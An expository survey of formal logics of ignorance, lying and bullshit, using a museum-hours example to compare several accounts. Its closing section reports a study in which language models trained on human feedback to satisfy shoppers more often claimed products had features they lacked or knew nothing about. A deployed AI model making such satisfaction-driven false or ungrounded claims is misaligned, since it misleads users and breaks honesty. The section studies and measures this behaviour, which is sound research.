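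- No belief either way: ¬B*p* ∧ ¬B¬*p*. Aldini and colleagues call this agnosticism.
- No knowledge either way: ¬K*p* ∧ ¬K¬*p*. The usual name is ignorance whether *p*.
- An unknown truth: *p* ∧ ¬K*p*.
- A false belief: B*p* ∧ ¬*p*.

The table applies them to the museum's informants, Sartre's prisoner, and a passer-by who correctly says that the museum is closed on Mondays, but only because he misread another museum's sign.

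| Speaker | No belief either way | No knowledge either way | Unknown truth | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tout | no | no | none | no |
| The resident | no | yes | the museum is closed | yes |
| The man fishing for a correction, the man showing off | yes | yes | the museum is closed | no |
| The passer-by | no | yes | the museum is closed | no |
| Sartre's prisoner | no | yes | the comrade is in the cemetery | yes |

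The prisoner is lying by the traditional definition, but he is also ignorant in every sense except the first. A liar believes that his statement is false, so he has a belief about it, but he may not know whether it is true.

Aldini and colleagues prove that ignorance whether *p* has exactly three sources. The person may have no belief either way, a false belief, like the resident's, or a true belief that is not knowledge, like the passer-by's. They call the passer-by's condition "doubting", although someone in it may feel quite sure. They also show that if *p* is true and someone does not know it, that person is ignorant whether *p*, because nobody can know ¬*p* when *p* is true.

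### Ignorance of a falsehood

The tout does not know that the museum is open on Mondays, because it isn't. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) describes a dispute that determines whether he is therefore ignorant that it is open. On the Standard View, which Pierre Le Morvan defends, ignorance is a lack of knowledge, so the tout is ignorant. On Rik Peels's New View, ignorance is the lack of a true belief, and people can be ignorant only of truths, so the tout is not. The two views also disagree about the passer-by, who has a true belief that the museum is closed but does not know it. Only the Standard View counts him as ignorant that it is closed.

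Kubyshkina and Petrolo illustrate a problem with the Standard View using the example of a woman who knows that 1 + 1 is not 3. She does not know that 1 + 1 = 3, but it seems wrong to call her ignorant of it. One explanation is that a person can only be ignorant of a truth, and another is that knowing a sentence is false is enough to rule out ignorance of it. The formula for ignorance whether fits the second explanation, since the woman knows the sentence's negation.

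The second explanation is more useful for classifying speakers. If a person could be ignorant only of something true, the man showing off would be ignorant that the museum is closed but not that it is open. This would reverse if the museum changed its hours without his hearing of it, even though his state of mind stayed the same. The formula for having no belief either way treats *p* and ¬*p* alike, whichever is true.

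The kind of ignorance can also affect blame. Peels imagines giving his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. He has no reason to suspect this, so he is blameless. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, and had noticed that the bar was open, he would be partly to blame. In *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025) adopt Peels's view that ignorance excuses fully only if the person believes the opposite of the truth or has never considered the matter. Someone who has considered it and suspended judgement has at most a partial excuse. By this reasoning, the resident has a better excuse for misinforming the tourist than the man who had no idea and spoke anyway.

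### Ignorance as a basic operator

The four formulas build ignorance out of belief, knowledge and truth. In 2004, Wiebe van der Hoek and Alessio Lomuscio instead proposed a logic in which ignorance has its own operator. "The agent is ignorant whether *p*" is true at a world if the agent's arrows lead to at least one world where *p* is true and at least one where it is false. This is the same condition as knowing neither *p* nor its negation. The languages differ in what else they can express, because without restrictions on the arrows, one cannot define the knowledge operator from the ignorance operator. Bonzio, Fano and colleagues (2023), in *A Logical Modeling of Severe Ignorance*, therefore think the proposal changes little.

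In 2021, Kubyshkina and Petrolo introduced an operator for ignorance as believing the opposite of the truth. It holds of *p* at a world if *p* is true there and false at every other world the agent's arrows lead to. If the agent's only arrow leads back to the real world, as the tout's does in the three-world model, there are no other worlds to check. The tout therefore counts as ignorant that the museum is closed, although he is the only informant who knows it. *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (2024) avoids this by checking all the worlds the arrows lead to. Its operator for radical ignorance applies to anyone who falsely believes either *p* or its negation, which includes both the resident and Sartre's prisoner.

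Bonzio and colleagues object more fundamentally that all these operators concern people who understand a sentence but are unsure or wrong about its truth. Their example is Max Planck, who knew that the theory of black-body radiation disagreed with experiment at high frequencies. He had no idea what kind of thing the cause could be, so he was not wondering which of several known causes was responsible.

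They also object to how ignorance whether behaves with "and". Before a chess match between Magnus and Jan, a spectator does not know whether Magnus will win or whether Jan will win. But she does know whether both will win, since a match cannot have two winners. Ignorance of two sentences therefore does not imply ignorance of their conjunction. Yet an examiner who finds a student ignorant of every topic on a course will conclude that the student is ignorant of the whole course. To capture this sense, Bonzio and colleagues give sentences a third value besides true and false. This value is infectious, meaning that a compound sentence has it whenever one of its parts does. An agent is severely ignorant of a sentence if it has the third value in every world the agent's arrows lead to. Severe ignorance of the parts therefore implies severe ignorance of the whole.

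Kubyshkina and colleagues also use a third value for sentences that the agent has never considered, but theirs is not infectious. If *p* is true and *q* has the third value, "*p* or *q*" is true in their model but has the third value in Bonzio and colleagues' model.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo's 2026 logic keeps two truth values and adds topics. Each basic sentence has a topic, a compound sentence combines the topics of its parts, and each agent grasps only some topics. An agent is ignorant whether a sentence is true if its topic goes beyond what the agent grasps, or if the agent's arrows lead both to worlds where it is true and to worlds where it is false. Kubyshkina and Petrolo adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Let *p* be "England can avoid war with France" and *q* be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". King William III was not ignorant whether *p*, but he had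 no concept of nuclear war. The sentence *p* ∧ (*q* ∨ ¬*q*) is logically equivalent to *p*, because the added part cannot be false. But in this logic he is ignorant whether the longer sentence is true, because it is partly about nuclear war.

In BIC, anyone who believes a sentence also believes everything equivalent to it. This matters for people who repeat words they do not understand. Suppose a museum guide recites from a script that a painting is a fine example of *sfumato*, without knowing what the word means. BIC can express at most that he has no belief either way, which is also true of a colleague who knows the term but cannot judge the painting. In BIC, the guide also believes that the painting either is or is not an example of *sfumato*. In the topic logic, he is ignorant even of that, but his colleague is not.

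### The ig() marker in FIDE

BIC needs no special device for ignorance. In FIDE, however, an empty model of another person means that the modeller assumes the person agrees with them. This is because Isaac and Bridewell adopted the rule that a model of someone else inherits the modeller's beliefs, but not the modeller's goals, and stores only the differences.

Suppose the tourist has looked up the hours and believes *q*, "the museum is closed on Mondays". When she starts talking to a stranger, FIDE adds a model of him inside hers. While nothing in it concerns *q*, the stranger counts as believing *q* too. If she decides that he sincerely believes the museum is open, FIDE stores not(*q*) among his beliefs, and the contradiction blocks the inheritance of *q*. But she may decide that he has no idea. Leaving *q* out would not record this, since he would inherit it again, and storing not(*q*)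 would give him a belief he lacks. Isaac and Bridewell therefore add a marker, ig(*q*), which blocks inheritance in the same way as a negation:

(B tourist *q*) and (B tourist (B stranger ig(*q*)))

The marker can also be nested one level deeper. A typical liar thinks that the hearer does not know the truth, so a tourist who suspects the tout of lying can record that he believes she is ignorant of *q*: (B tourist (B tout (B tourist ig(*q*)))).

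Treating ignorance like negation is enough to block inheritance, but the two differ logically. Someone who is ignorant whether the museum is closed is also ignorant whether it is open, whereas denying that it is closed is the opposite of denying that it is open. In BIC, this symmetry of ignorance follows from the formula. Isaac and Bridewell leave rules of inference to later work, so FIDE has no rule that derives ig(not(*q*)) from ig(*q*).

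### Not knowing that one does not know

In BIC, people who have no belief about something always believe that they have none. Suppose that *a* has no belief about *p*.

1. By definition, ¬B_a *p* and ¬B_a ¬*p*.
2. Axiom 5 turns the absence of a belief into a belief about its absence, so B_a ¬B_a *p* and B_a ¬B_a ¬*p*.
3. To believe both is to believe their conjunction, so B_a (¬B_a *p* ∧ ¬B_a ¬*p*).

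Axioms 4 and 5 together also mean that nobody can be undecided about their own beliefs. If the man showing off had said "I believe the museum is open", he would have said something he believed to be false, since he is aware that he does not believe it is open.

FIDE has the same consequence for a different reason. It stores the ig() marker among an agent's beliefs, which the agent can access. As Isaac and Bridewell put it, FIDE represents "known–unknowns, but not unknown–unknowns".

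Real people can be wrong about whether they have a belief. A hotel porter may say confidently that he knows the museum's Monday hours, then find when he tries to state them that he has no idea. Before he tried, he had no belief about them and did not realise it, which is a contradiction in BIC.

The resident fails to realise his ignorance in another way. He believes he knows that the museum is open (*p*), and he does not know that he doesn't know it. Aldini and colleagues derive the second claim from the first. His beliefs are consistent, so he does not believe that he fails to know *p*. Knowledge requires belief, so he does not know that he fails to know *p*. BIC can express that his belief in *p* is false, but it has no knowledge operator, so it cannot express either claim about what he knows.

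In *Ignorance of ignorance*, Fine (2017) used a logic of knowledge to prove that, under plausible assumptions, nobody can know that they are ignorant of their own ignorance. Being ignorant of one's ignorance here means not knowing whether one is ignorant whether *p*. In Fine's logic, only truths can be known, and people who know something also know that they know it. The logic does not include axiom 5, under which people who don't know something would know that they don't know it.

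1. II*p* implies I*p*. Someone who knew whether *p* would know that he knew, and so would not be ignorant whether he was ignorant.
2. II*p* therefore implies I*p* ∧ ¬KI*p*: he is ignorant whether *p* and does not know that he is. Fine calls this Rumsfeld ignorance. It also implies II*p*, since nobody who is ignorant can know that he is not.
3. Nobody can know that he is Rumsfeld ignorant. He would have to know I*p*, and it would also have to be true that he does not know it.
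4. So someone for whom II*p* is true cannot know this, and cannot know the opposite either, because the opposite is false. He is ignorant whether II*p*, and the same reasoning applies at every further level.

Logicians call this the black hole of ignorance. Step 2 also makes Rumsfeld ignorance definable in terms of ordinary ignorance. Fan (2024) points out in *Axiomatizing Rumsfeld Ignorance* that this makes the search for separate axioms trivial. Fan avoids the problem by using two sets of arrows, one contained in the other, so that Rumsfeld ignorance is no longer definable in terms of ordinary ignorance.

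With axiom 5 for knowledge, II*p* is impossible. Aldini and colleagues think this axiom is too strong an assumption about people, and look for milder conditions that keep someone out of the black hole. Knowing that one has no belief either way is enough, so the man fishing for a correction avoids it if he knows that he has no view. The resident would avoid it if he knew that he believed the museum was open and also knew that he did not know it. He would then know that his belief was either false or true without being knowledge, but he would not know which.

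Without axiom 5 for belief, BIC could describe the porter. If *i* stands for "I have no belief about the museum's hours", his condition is *i* ∧ ¬B_a *i*, which has the form of Moore's sentence. The earlier proof that nobody can believe such a sentence about themselves does not use axiom 5, so it would still hold. The porter could be unaware of his ignorance, but he could not sincerely say that he was unaware of it.

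Other logics weaken axiom 5 by adding awareness. In the theory that *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) uses, people who do not know something know that they do not know it only if they are aware of it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) also makes awareness a condition of explicit knowledge, and counts people as aware of a sentence only if they are aware of every basic sentence in it. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2018) adds quantifiers, so that a tourist can know that she has never thought of some facts about the city without knowing which ones.

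Unawareness rarely explains ignorance about what one is saying, though, because someone who says that the museum is open has usually thought about whether it is. Unawareness matters more for what people leave unsaid. In a logic with awareness, the tout who never thinks of the museum café's prices need not believe that he is not mentioning them.

### Confidence and thresholds

In BIC, a person either believes something or doesn't, but people are often only partly sure. One way to add degrees of confidence is to set a threshold and say that a person believes something when their confidence in it reaches that threshold.

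Suppose a speaker is 70% sure that the museum is closed but tells the tourist it is open, wanting her to believe him. If belief requires 60% confidence, he believes it is closed and is lying. If it requires 90%, he has no belief either way, and by BIC's definition he is bullshitting. In general, with a threshold *t* above one half, he has no belief about *p* when his confidence in *p* is strictly between 1 − *t* and *t*. This range is between 40% and 60% for a threshold of 60%, but between 10% and 90% for a threshold of 90%, which is wide enough to include most guesses and hunches.

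Threshold belief does not obey BIC's axioms, so the difficulty is more than the practical one of choosing a threshold. Suppose the speaker knows that the museum closes on exactly one day a week, and thinks it equally likely to be Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. For each of these days, he is about 67% sure that the museum is open. With a threshold of 60%, he believes of each day that the museum is open that day. In BIC he would then have to believe that it is open on all three, which he knows is false. Raising the threshold does not help, because a large enough lottery creates the same problem for any threshold short of complete certainty. At 90%, a lottery with ten tickets and one winner is large enough, because he is 90% sure of each ticket that it will lose.

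The failure affects honesty too. Sakama and colleagues prove that sincerely communicating two sentences is the same as sincerely communicating their conjunction. But with a 60% threshold, the speaker could sincerely tell the tourist, in three separate sentences, that the museum is open on each of the three days. If he joined the sentences with "and", he would be saying something he was certain was false. Requiring certainty for belief would restore the axioms, but then hardly anyone would believe anything, and most ordinary lies would count as bullshit.

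*Strength Factors* (2017) grades belief without numbers, by comparing how reasonable it is for someone to believe a sentence, believe its negation, or withhold belief. Withholding belief means having no belief either way (¬B*p* ∧ ¬B¬*p*). There is "some presumption in favor" of a sentence if believing it is more reasonable than believing its negation, and the sentence is "beyond reasonable doubt" if believing it is more reasonable than withholding belief. The speaker who is 70% sure that the museum is closed might have a presumption in favour of its being closed, even though withholding belief is more reasonable. He would then fall between ignorance and belief.

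### Lying with partial confidence

Philosophers have also tried to change the definition of lying so that it applies directly to degrees of confidence. Marsili's *Lying and Certainty* compares these proposals using the example of a politician who tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. If the politician thinks this is probably false, he seems to be lying, though he does not fully believe it is false.

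Carson's stronger condition, that the speaker believes the statement to be false or probably false, covers this case. But if "probably" requires 75% confidence, the condition excludes a politician who is 60% sure that Iraq has no such weapons, and Marsili sees no reason to treat him differently. Carson's weaker condition, that the speaker does not believe the statement, includes him but also includes people with no opinion, whom Marsili would call bullshitters. Marsili proposes a condition between the two, that a liar is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

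The table compares the conditions for speakers who want to be believed. For Carson's weaker condition, it counts 60% confidence as belief.

| Confidence that the statement is false | BIC, 60% threshold | BIC, 90% threshold | Carson, stronger | Carson, weaker | Marsili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | lie | lie | lie | lie | lie |
| 75% | lie | no belief | lie | lie | lie |
| 60% | lie | no belief | not a lie | lie | lie |
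| 50% | no belief | no belief | not a lie | lie | not a lie |
| 25% | sincere | no belief | not a lie | not a lie | not a lie |

Marsili's condition needs no threshold for belief, but it leaves very little room for ignorance. Anyone who is even slightly more confident that a statement is false than that it is true is lying when he makes it. Only people who are evenly balanced, or who have no degree of confidence at all, count as having no view. Marsili distinguishes these two states, which is impossible with a single number. Someone who has weighed the evidence and found it equal on both sides has 50% confidence, while Planck had no particular cause in mind to which he could have assigned a number.

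Speakers can also express degrees of confidence. Suppose the politician is 75% sure that Iraq has the weapons. If he says that it certainly has them, he overstates his confidence by 25 points. If he says that perhaps it has them, which Marsili puts at 50%, he understates it by the same amount. Marsili observes that the overstatement seems more insincere, because the understatement sounds like caution. Insincerity therefore depends on more than the size of the gap between a speaker's actual and expressed confidence.

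In *Lying, risk and accuracy*, Krauss (2017) rejects both the traditional condition and Marsili's. He argues that liars are blameworthy because they expect to make the hearer's beliefs less accurate and so to put her at risk. Someone who is 60% sure it will rain but says it won't imposes this risk, even if 60% is too little to count as belief. Denying that he lies would be as arbitrary as defining theft as taking at least $100. Krauss proposes that liars must expect the hearer's degree of confidence to become less accurate if she trusts them.

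This can make someone a liar for saying what he thinks is more likely true than false. In Krauss's example, a speaker is 51% confident of a claim and her hearer is 50% confident. The speaker asserts it flatly, expecting the hearer's confidence to rise to 80%. If we measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, a speaker expects to make the hearer's belief less accurate exactly when the hearer's confidence will end up further from the speaker's than it was before. Here the distance grows from 1 point to 29.

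But the same calculation also classifies some people who seem honest as liars. Suppose a speaker is 90% sure that the museum is open and says so to a tourist who is already 85% sure and will take his word as certain. The gap between their confidence levels grows from 5 points to 10, so he meets Krauss's condition for lying. Krauss discusses the opposite case, in which a speaker who is 60% confident of something denies it to someone who is 90% confident, knowing that this will bring her down to about 60%. He says what he thinks is probably false but expects to make her more accurate, so he does not meet the condition. Krauss accepts this result, partly because the speaker does not intend to deceive. The condition seems better at measuring the harm a statement is likely to do than at identifying lies.

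Krauss included the words "if she trusts them" in his condition so that it would be compatible with either view of bald-faced lies. *Gradual Lies* (2026) overlooks these words when it objects that he must exclude bald-faced lies because they leave nobody worse off. The student who denies cheating does not expect the dean to believe him, but he can still think that believing him would leave the dean worse off.

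## Bullshit: speaking without regard for truth

The man showing off does not know whether the museum is open on Mondays. He could have admitted that, but he tells the tourist that it is open because he wants to seem knowledgeable, and for that purpose it makes no difference whether he is right. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt 1988, first published in 1986) gave the standard philosophical description of this attitude, taking "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. BIC's formula for bullshit refers only to a lack of belief, so it covers some speakers who are not indifferent and misses others who are.

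### Frankfurt's account

Frankfurt's main example is a Fourth of July orator who talks bombastically about "our great and blessed country" and the divine guidance of its Founding Fathers. The orator wants his listeners to see him as deeply patriotic. He is not trying to change their beliefs about American history, and the truth of what he says does not matter to him.

Another example comes from a memoir by Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein. She had just had her tonsils out, and told him that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied in disgust that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt thinks this reaction was absurdly intolerant, if it happened at all, but he uses it to isolate the fault of speaking without concern for the truth. Pascal was not lying, because she did feel bad. She had not made a careless mistake either, because she was not trying to describe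 her feelings accurately.

Liars pay attention to the truth. To invent a lie, they must think they know what is true, and to make it effective, they must fit it to the surrounding facts. Bullshitters are free of these constraints, and what they say may turn out to be true. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy of the real thing but is still fake because of how it was made.

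In Frankfurt's view, bullshitters hide something by pretending that they are trying to report the facts. The pretence works because hearers expect assertions to share information, which is the function of assertion on the basic accounts that Kotzee describes. There is no such pretence in a bull session, where friends try out opinions on politics, religion or sex and nobody assumes that they mean them.

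### Rival accounts

Frankfurt defines bullshit by the speaker's state of mind. Cohen, in *Deeper into Bullshit*, describes another kind, common in academic writing, that depends only on the text. Such a text is obscure and cannot be clarified, because any clear version would no longer be recognisable as a version of what the author wrote. An honest person can write it. Cohen calls a sentence by the philosopher Étienne Balibar about dialectic and class struggle a perfect specimen, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

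Cohen also gives a test, which he credits to Arthur Brown. A text is unclear if adding or removing "not" makes no difference to how plausible it is. As stated, the test wrongly counts some clear sentences as unclear, such as "The number of stars in our galaxy is even", which is exactly as plausible as its negation. According to the magazine Prospect, Frankfurt objected that Cohen refuses to define "clear". It is also hard to know that nobody will ever clarify a text, since one that seems hopelessly obscure may just be original and difficult. BIC cannot represent Cohen's kind of bullshit, because every sentence in its language is either true or false at each world.

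Carson objects to Frankfurt's account because bullshitters, he argues, can care a great deal about whether their statements are true. A student who cannot answer an exam question may fill the page with other statements about the subject, checking each one because the examiner will deduct marks for errors. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) makes a similar objection using what it calls "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as graphs that are literally accurate but present the data deceptively.

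Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, restate their earlier proposal, which can handle the student. They treat a conversation as an inquiry made up of smaller questions under discussion, and bullshitters as indifferent to that inquiry. The student cares whether her sentences are true, but she is not trying to answer the examiner's question. An ordinary liar does care about the question. In one of their examples, Jerry would rather stay home and watch television, so he turns down Ben's dinner invitation by saying he is having dinner with his mother. On this account, Jerry is lying but not bullshitting, because he wants Ben to accept a particular answer to the question of what Jerry is doing that evening.

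### The BIC formulas

Sakama and colleagues start from Frankfurt's remark that a bullshitter's statement rests neither on a belief that it is true nor on a belief that it is false. They define bullshit as communicating something one has no belief about:

BS_ab(p) = C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

Their example is a financial consultant who charges by the hour and advises a client to buy stocks, without the expertise to know whether this is good advice. He earns the same whatever the client believes about stocks, as long as she thinks his advice is expert. He is therefore free to communicate whichever of *p* and ¬*p* she will believe more easily.

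A salesperson who earns commission but knows nothing about the product is also bullshitting when he says that its quality is high. Unlike the consultant, he needs the customer to believe this particular claim. Sakama and colleagues call his case intentional bullshit:

I-BS_ab(p) = BS_ab(p) ∧ I_a B_b p

Caminada's earlier *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* defines bullshit using knowledge instead of belief, as uttering *p* while knowing neither *p* nor ¬*p*. If people can know only truths, the honest resident and Sartre's prisoner are bullshitters under this definition. Caminada also considers a weaker notion of knowledge, which depends on how well someone can defend a claim against criticism. Suppose Alex and Bob both say that a bank is about to fail because of its mortgage investments, but only Bob knows that the finance minister has promised to rescue the bank and that the state cannot afford to.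 Alex's claim is then more bullshit than Bob's, although both men believe what they say and both are sincere in BIC.

Barry O'Neill formalizes what he calls talking through your hat as C_ab *p* ∧ ¬B_a *p*. This omits the last condition of the BIC formula, so it also covers liars, who do not believe what they say.

The BIC definitions imply that anyone who communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it is being sincere, lying or bullshitting:

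C_ab p ∧ I_a B_b p ↔ I-SINC_ab(p) ∨ LIE_ab(p) ∨ I-BS_ab(p)

Here I-SINC is intentional sincere communication. From right to left, the claim is immediate, because all three definitions include C_ab *p* and I_a B_b *p*. From left to right:

1. Either *a* believes *p* or not. If *a* does, this is intentional sincere communication.
2. If not, either *a* believes ¬*p* or not. If *a* does, this is a lie.
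3. If *a* believes neither, this is intentional bullshit.

By axiom D, nobody believes both *p* and ¬*p*, so exactly one of the three applies. The proof does not depend on any theory of bullshit. The formula covers everyone the other two definitions leave out, whether or not they care about the truth.

BIC's definitions of sincerity, lying and bullshitting do not cover bald-faced liars, like the student who denies cheating. They are not sincere, they are not lying because they do not intend to deceive, and they are not bullshitting because they have a belief about what they say.

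Combining two bullshit statements, unlike combining two lies, can also produce a statement of a different kind. Suppose a job applicant knows that one of her two referees dislikes her, but not which one. She has no belief about whether either particular referee admires her, so she is intentionally bullshitting when she says of each that he does. But her two claims taken together are a lie, because she believes that at least one of them is false.

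### Indifferent speakers who have beliefs

Suppose the man showing off happens to believe that the museum is open, but still says so only to seem knowledgeable. For Frankfurt he is bullshitting, because his belief has no influence on what he says, but in BIC he is now communicating sincerely.

The formula also fails when an indifferent speaker believes that a statement is false. In BIC, nobody can lie and bullshit about the same sentence, since a liar believes ¬*p* and a bullshitter does not. Frankfurt's essay also separates lying from bullshitting, but about two decades later he accepted that they can overlap. He presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring about the truth, which makes what they say bullshit. If they know that a claim is false, they are also lying.

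Stokke and Fallis give the example of an orator who tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree to look patriotic, although her own research has convinced her that it is false. They compare her with Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella before his trip to Chicago. Louise tells him that it always rains there at that time of year, which she believes is false. Like Jerry, Louise wants her listener to believe a particular falsehood. But some people feel that she is bullshitting and Jerry is not.

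To explain this difference, Stokke and Fallis explore a test on which a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would say the same thing for the same reasons whether or not she believed it. Louise would mention the rain to sell the umbrella either way. If Jerry really had been having dinner with his mother, he would have had a different reason for saying so, because he would have been telling Ben the truth. Stokke and Fallis admit that one could question this contrast, since Louise, too, might have mentioned the rain because it was true if it really had been raining.

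They also discuss a definition by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, on which there are two ways to bullshit. In the first, the speaker's primary goal does not involve the hearer believing the statement because they trust the speaker's honesty. In the second, the goal does involve this, but the speaker has no belief about whether the statement is true. The table compares the definitions.

| Speaker | BIC | Bullshit for Easwaran? | Bullshit by the test of reasons? |
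|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry, inventing a dinner | lie | no | no |
| Louise, inventing rain | lie | no | yes |
| Orator who believes the story is false | neither a lie about truth nor bullshit | yes | yes |
| Orator who believes the story is true | sincere | yes | yes |
| Salesperson on commission | intentional bullshit | yes | yes |
| Consultant charging by the hour | bullshit | yes | perhaps not |

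The last row is a problem for the test. Caminada points out that a consultant who charges by the hour has no reason to lie, so he might as well tell the truth if he happens to know it. If the consultant would have advised against stocks had he believed they were a bad investment, then his beliefs would have guided his advice, but he has none about whether stocks are a good investment. The test therefore excludes the example that Sakama and colleagues use to introduce bullshit.

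The test depends on what speakers would have said if their beliefs had been different, and on their reasons for saying it. BIC has no operators for either, so another belief condition would not be enough to add Louise and the orators to it.

### Bullshit about one's own beliefs

In BIC, people can lie about what they believe, but they cannot bullshit about it. For example, *a* cannot bullshit about B_a *p* by saying "I believe that the museum is open".

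1. By the definition, ¬B_a B_a *p* and ¬B_a ¬B_a *p*.
2. If *a* believed *p*, axiom 4 would give B_a B_a *p*. So *a* does not believe *p*.
3. Axiom 5 then gives B_a ¬B_a *p*, which contradicts the first step.

The same holds for "I do not believe that the museum is open", because the formula treats a sentence and its negation alike. The bridge axioms extend the result to intentions, so a salesperson who says "I am trying to get you to believe me" must be either sincere or saying something he believes is false.

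This fits badly with Frankfurt's view of sincerity. Batista (2020), in *On Bullshit*, quotes the end of Frankfurt's essay, where Frankfurt denies that the truth about oneself is the easiest truth to know. He says our own natures are less stable than those of other things, and to that extent "sincerity itself is bullshit". Axioms 4 and 5 assume the opposite, at least about beliefs. Without axiom 5, people could be undecided about their own beliefs, and so could bullshit about them according to the BIC formula.

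Dropping the axiom would still not capture Frankfurt's account. A politician who says "I believe in this country" may know whether he does, and say it only because voters like to hear it. Such a politician is indifferent to the truth about himself but not ignorant of it. Pascal's remark is easier to model because BIC has no operator for feelings, so "I feel like a run-over dog" is an ordinary sentence *p*, about which she may have no belief.

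### What else a liar communicates

When the tout tells the tourist that the museum is open on Mondays (*p*), BIC implies that he also communicates everything that follows from *p*, including that the museum is open on Mondays or Tuesdays (*p* ∨ *q*).

1. *p* → (*p* ∨ *q*) is a theorem, so by the rule about theorems C_ab(*p* → (*p* ∨ *q*)).
2. The tout communicates *p*, so by axiom K for communication he also communicates *p* ∨ *q*.
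3. He intends the tourist to believe *p*. Since *p* ∨ *q* follows from *p*, he also intends her to believe *p* ∨ *q*.

How BIC classifies this second communication depends on what he believes about Tuesdays. He already believes ¬*p*.

- If he has no belief about *q*, he has none about *p* ∨ *q* either. Believing *p* ∨ *q* together with ¬*p* would commit him to *q*, and believing its negation would commit him to ¬*q*. So he intentionally bullshits about *p* ∨ *q*.
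- If he believes *q*, he believes *p* ∨ *q*. So he sincerely communicates it.
- If he believes ¬*q*, he believes that *p* ∨ *q* is false. So he lies about it.

With suitable choices of *q*, a liar can lie, bullshit and communicate sincerely all at once while saying only that the museum is open on Mondays. Sincere speakers never do this, because they believe everything that follows from what they believe. Bullshitters can sincerely communicate some consequences of their bullshit, but they cannot lie about any of them, because if they believed a consequence of *p* was false, they would also have to believe *p* was false.

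Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom may be too strong, but they intend C_ab to include what a speaker communicates implicitly. On that reading, it is reasonable to say that the tout informs the tourist that the museum is open on at least one of the two days, but less reasonable to call this a separate act of sincerity or bullshit. The operator represents the information in a message, whereas honesty and dishonesty concern what someone chose to say. In the model, every agent also communicates every theorem to everyone and believes it, so even a man who says nothing is sincerely communicating that the museum is either open or not open.

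One remedy would be to add an operator for explicit statements that does not extend to their consequences, and use it in the definitions. The proof that intentional communication is always either sincere, a lie or bullshit would still work, because it depends only on the speaker's beliefs. The proof that adding a lie to a true statement makes the whole a lie would need the further assumption that people who state two things also state their conjunction.

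### Bullshit as a habit

Sakama and colleagues consider lies worse than bullshit, and propose that agents should never lie if they can achieve the same objective by bullshitting. Frankfurt quotes similar advice that a character in an Eric Ambler novel receives from his father: "Never tell a lie when you can bullshit your way through." Frankfurt points out that a liar inserts one falsehood at a particular point among the facts, while bullshitting one's way through is a whole programme of talk in which the speaker is prepared to fake the context as well.

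Frankfurt nevertheless thinks bullshit is the greater enemy of the truth. People who habitually say whatever suits them may stop paying attention to the facts, whereas liars still pay attention to them. This does not contradict Sakama and colleagues' ranking, because they compare single acts and Frankfurt is worried about a habit. The BIC formula can describe the acts but not the habit.

A habit of bullshitting is easier to detect from many statements than from one. Caminada suggests that clients judge a consultant by checking his advice on a small topic they know well, as readers might judge a magazine on international politics by what it prints about their own country. This check would expose an ill-informed consultant, but it would not show whether he was bullshitting, because an honest consultant with bad information would also fail it. Measuring indifference to truth requires comparing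 a speaker's statements with his beliefs.

### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, make this comparison for language models, the programs behind chatbots. For each of many statements, they estimate the model's degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, and record whether the model claims that the statement is true or false. The Bullshit Index is one minus the strength of the correlation between belief and claim:

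BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(k(1 − k))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of its beliefs is σ, and *k* is the proportion of statements it claims are true. An invented example with four statements shows how the index works.

| Belief that the statement is true | Honest speaker claims | Consistent liar claims | Indifferent speaker claims |
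|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true | false | true |
| 0.7 | true | false | false |
| 0.3 | false | true | false |
| 0.1 | false | true | true |
| **r** | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 |
| **BI** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

The honest speaker and the liar have the same low index, because both speakers' claims depend on their beliefs. They differ in the sign of *r*. The indifferent speaker has the highest possible index even though he is fairly sure about every statement. If 60% confidence is enough for belief, none of his claims would count as bullshit under the BIC formula.

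Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for responses people rate highly. They compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions of the same models trained this way to satisfy shoppers. An assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature, such as whether a television has a certain kind of screen. Liang and colleagues turned 1,200 shopping scenarios into 3,600 by varying what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. Another language model judged what the assistant claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

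| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the assistant believes only what it has been told, the middle row corresponds to intentional bullshit in BIC and the bottom row to lies. Both became far more common, and a statistical test showed a larger effect when the assistant had no information. Llama-2-7b changed similarly.

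On the original scenarios, training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model made more claims, especially when its measured belief in them was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. The training achieved its purpose, since over 80% of responses now received the top satisfaction rating.

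However, the index is a flawed measure of indifference. A salesperson who says that every product is excellent, whatever he believes, is almost completely indifferent. But he never claims that such a statement is false, so μ₀ is undefined, and so is his index. The trained model was moving toward this behavior, though it still claimed the feature more often when the product had it. A low index does not rule out bullshit either. Carson's exam student would score close to 0 because she checks all her statements.

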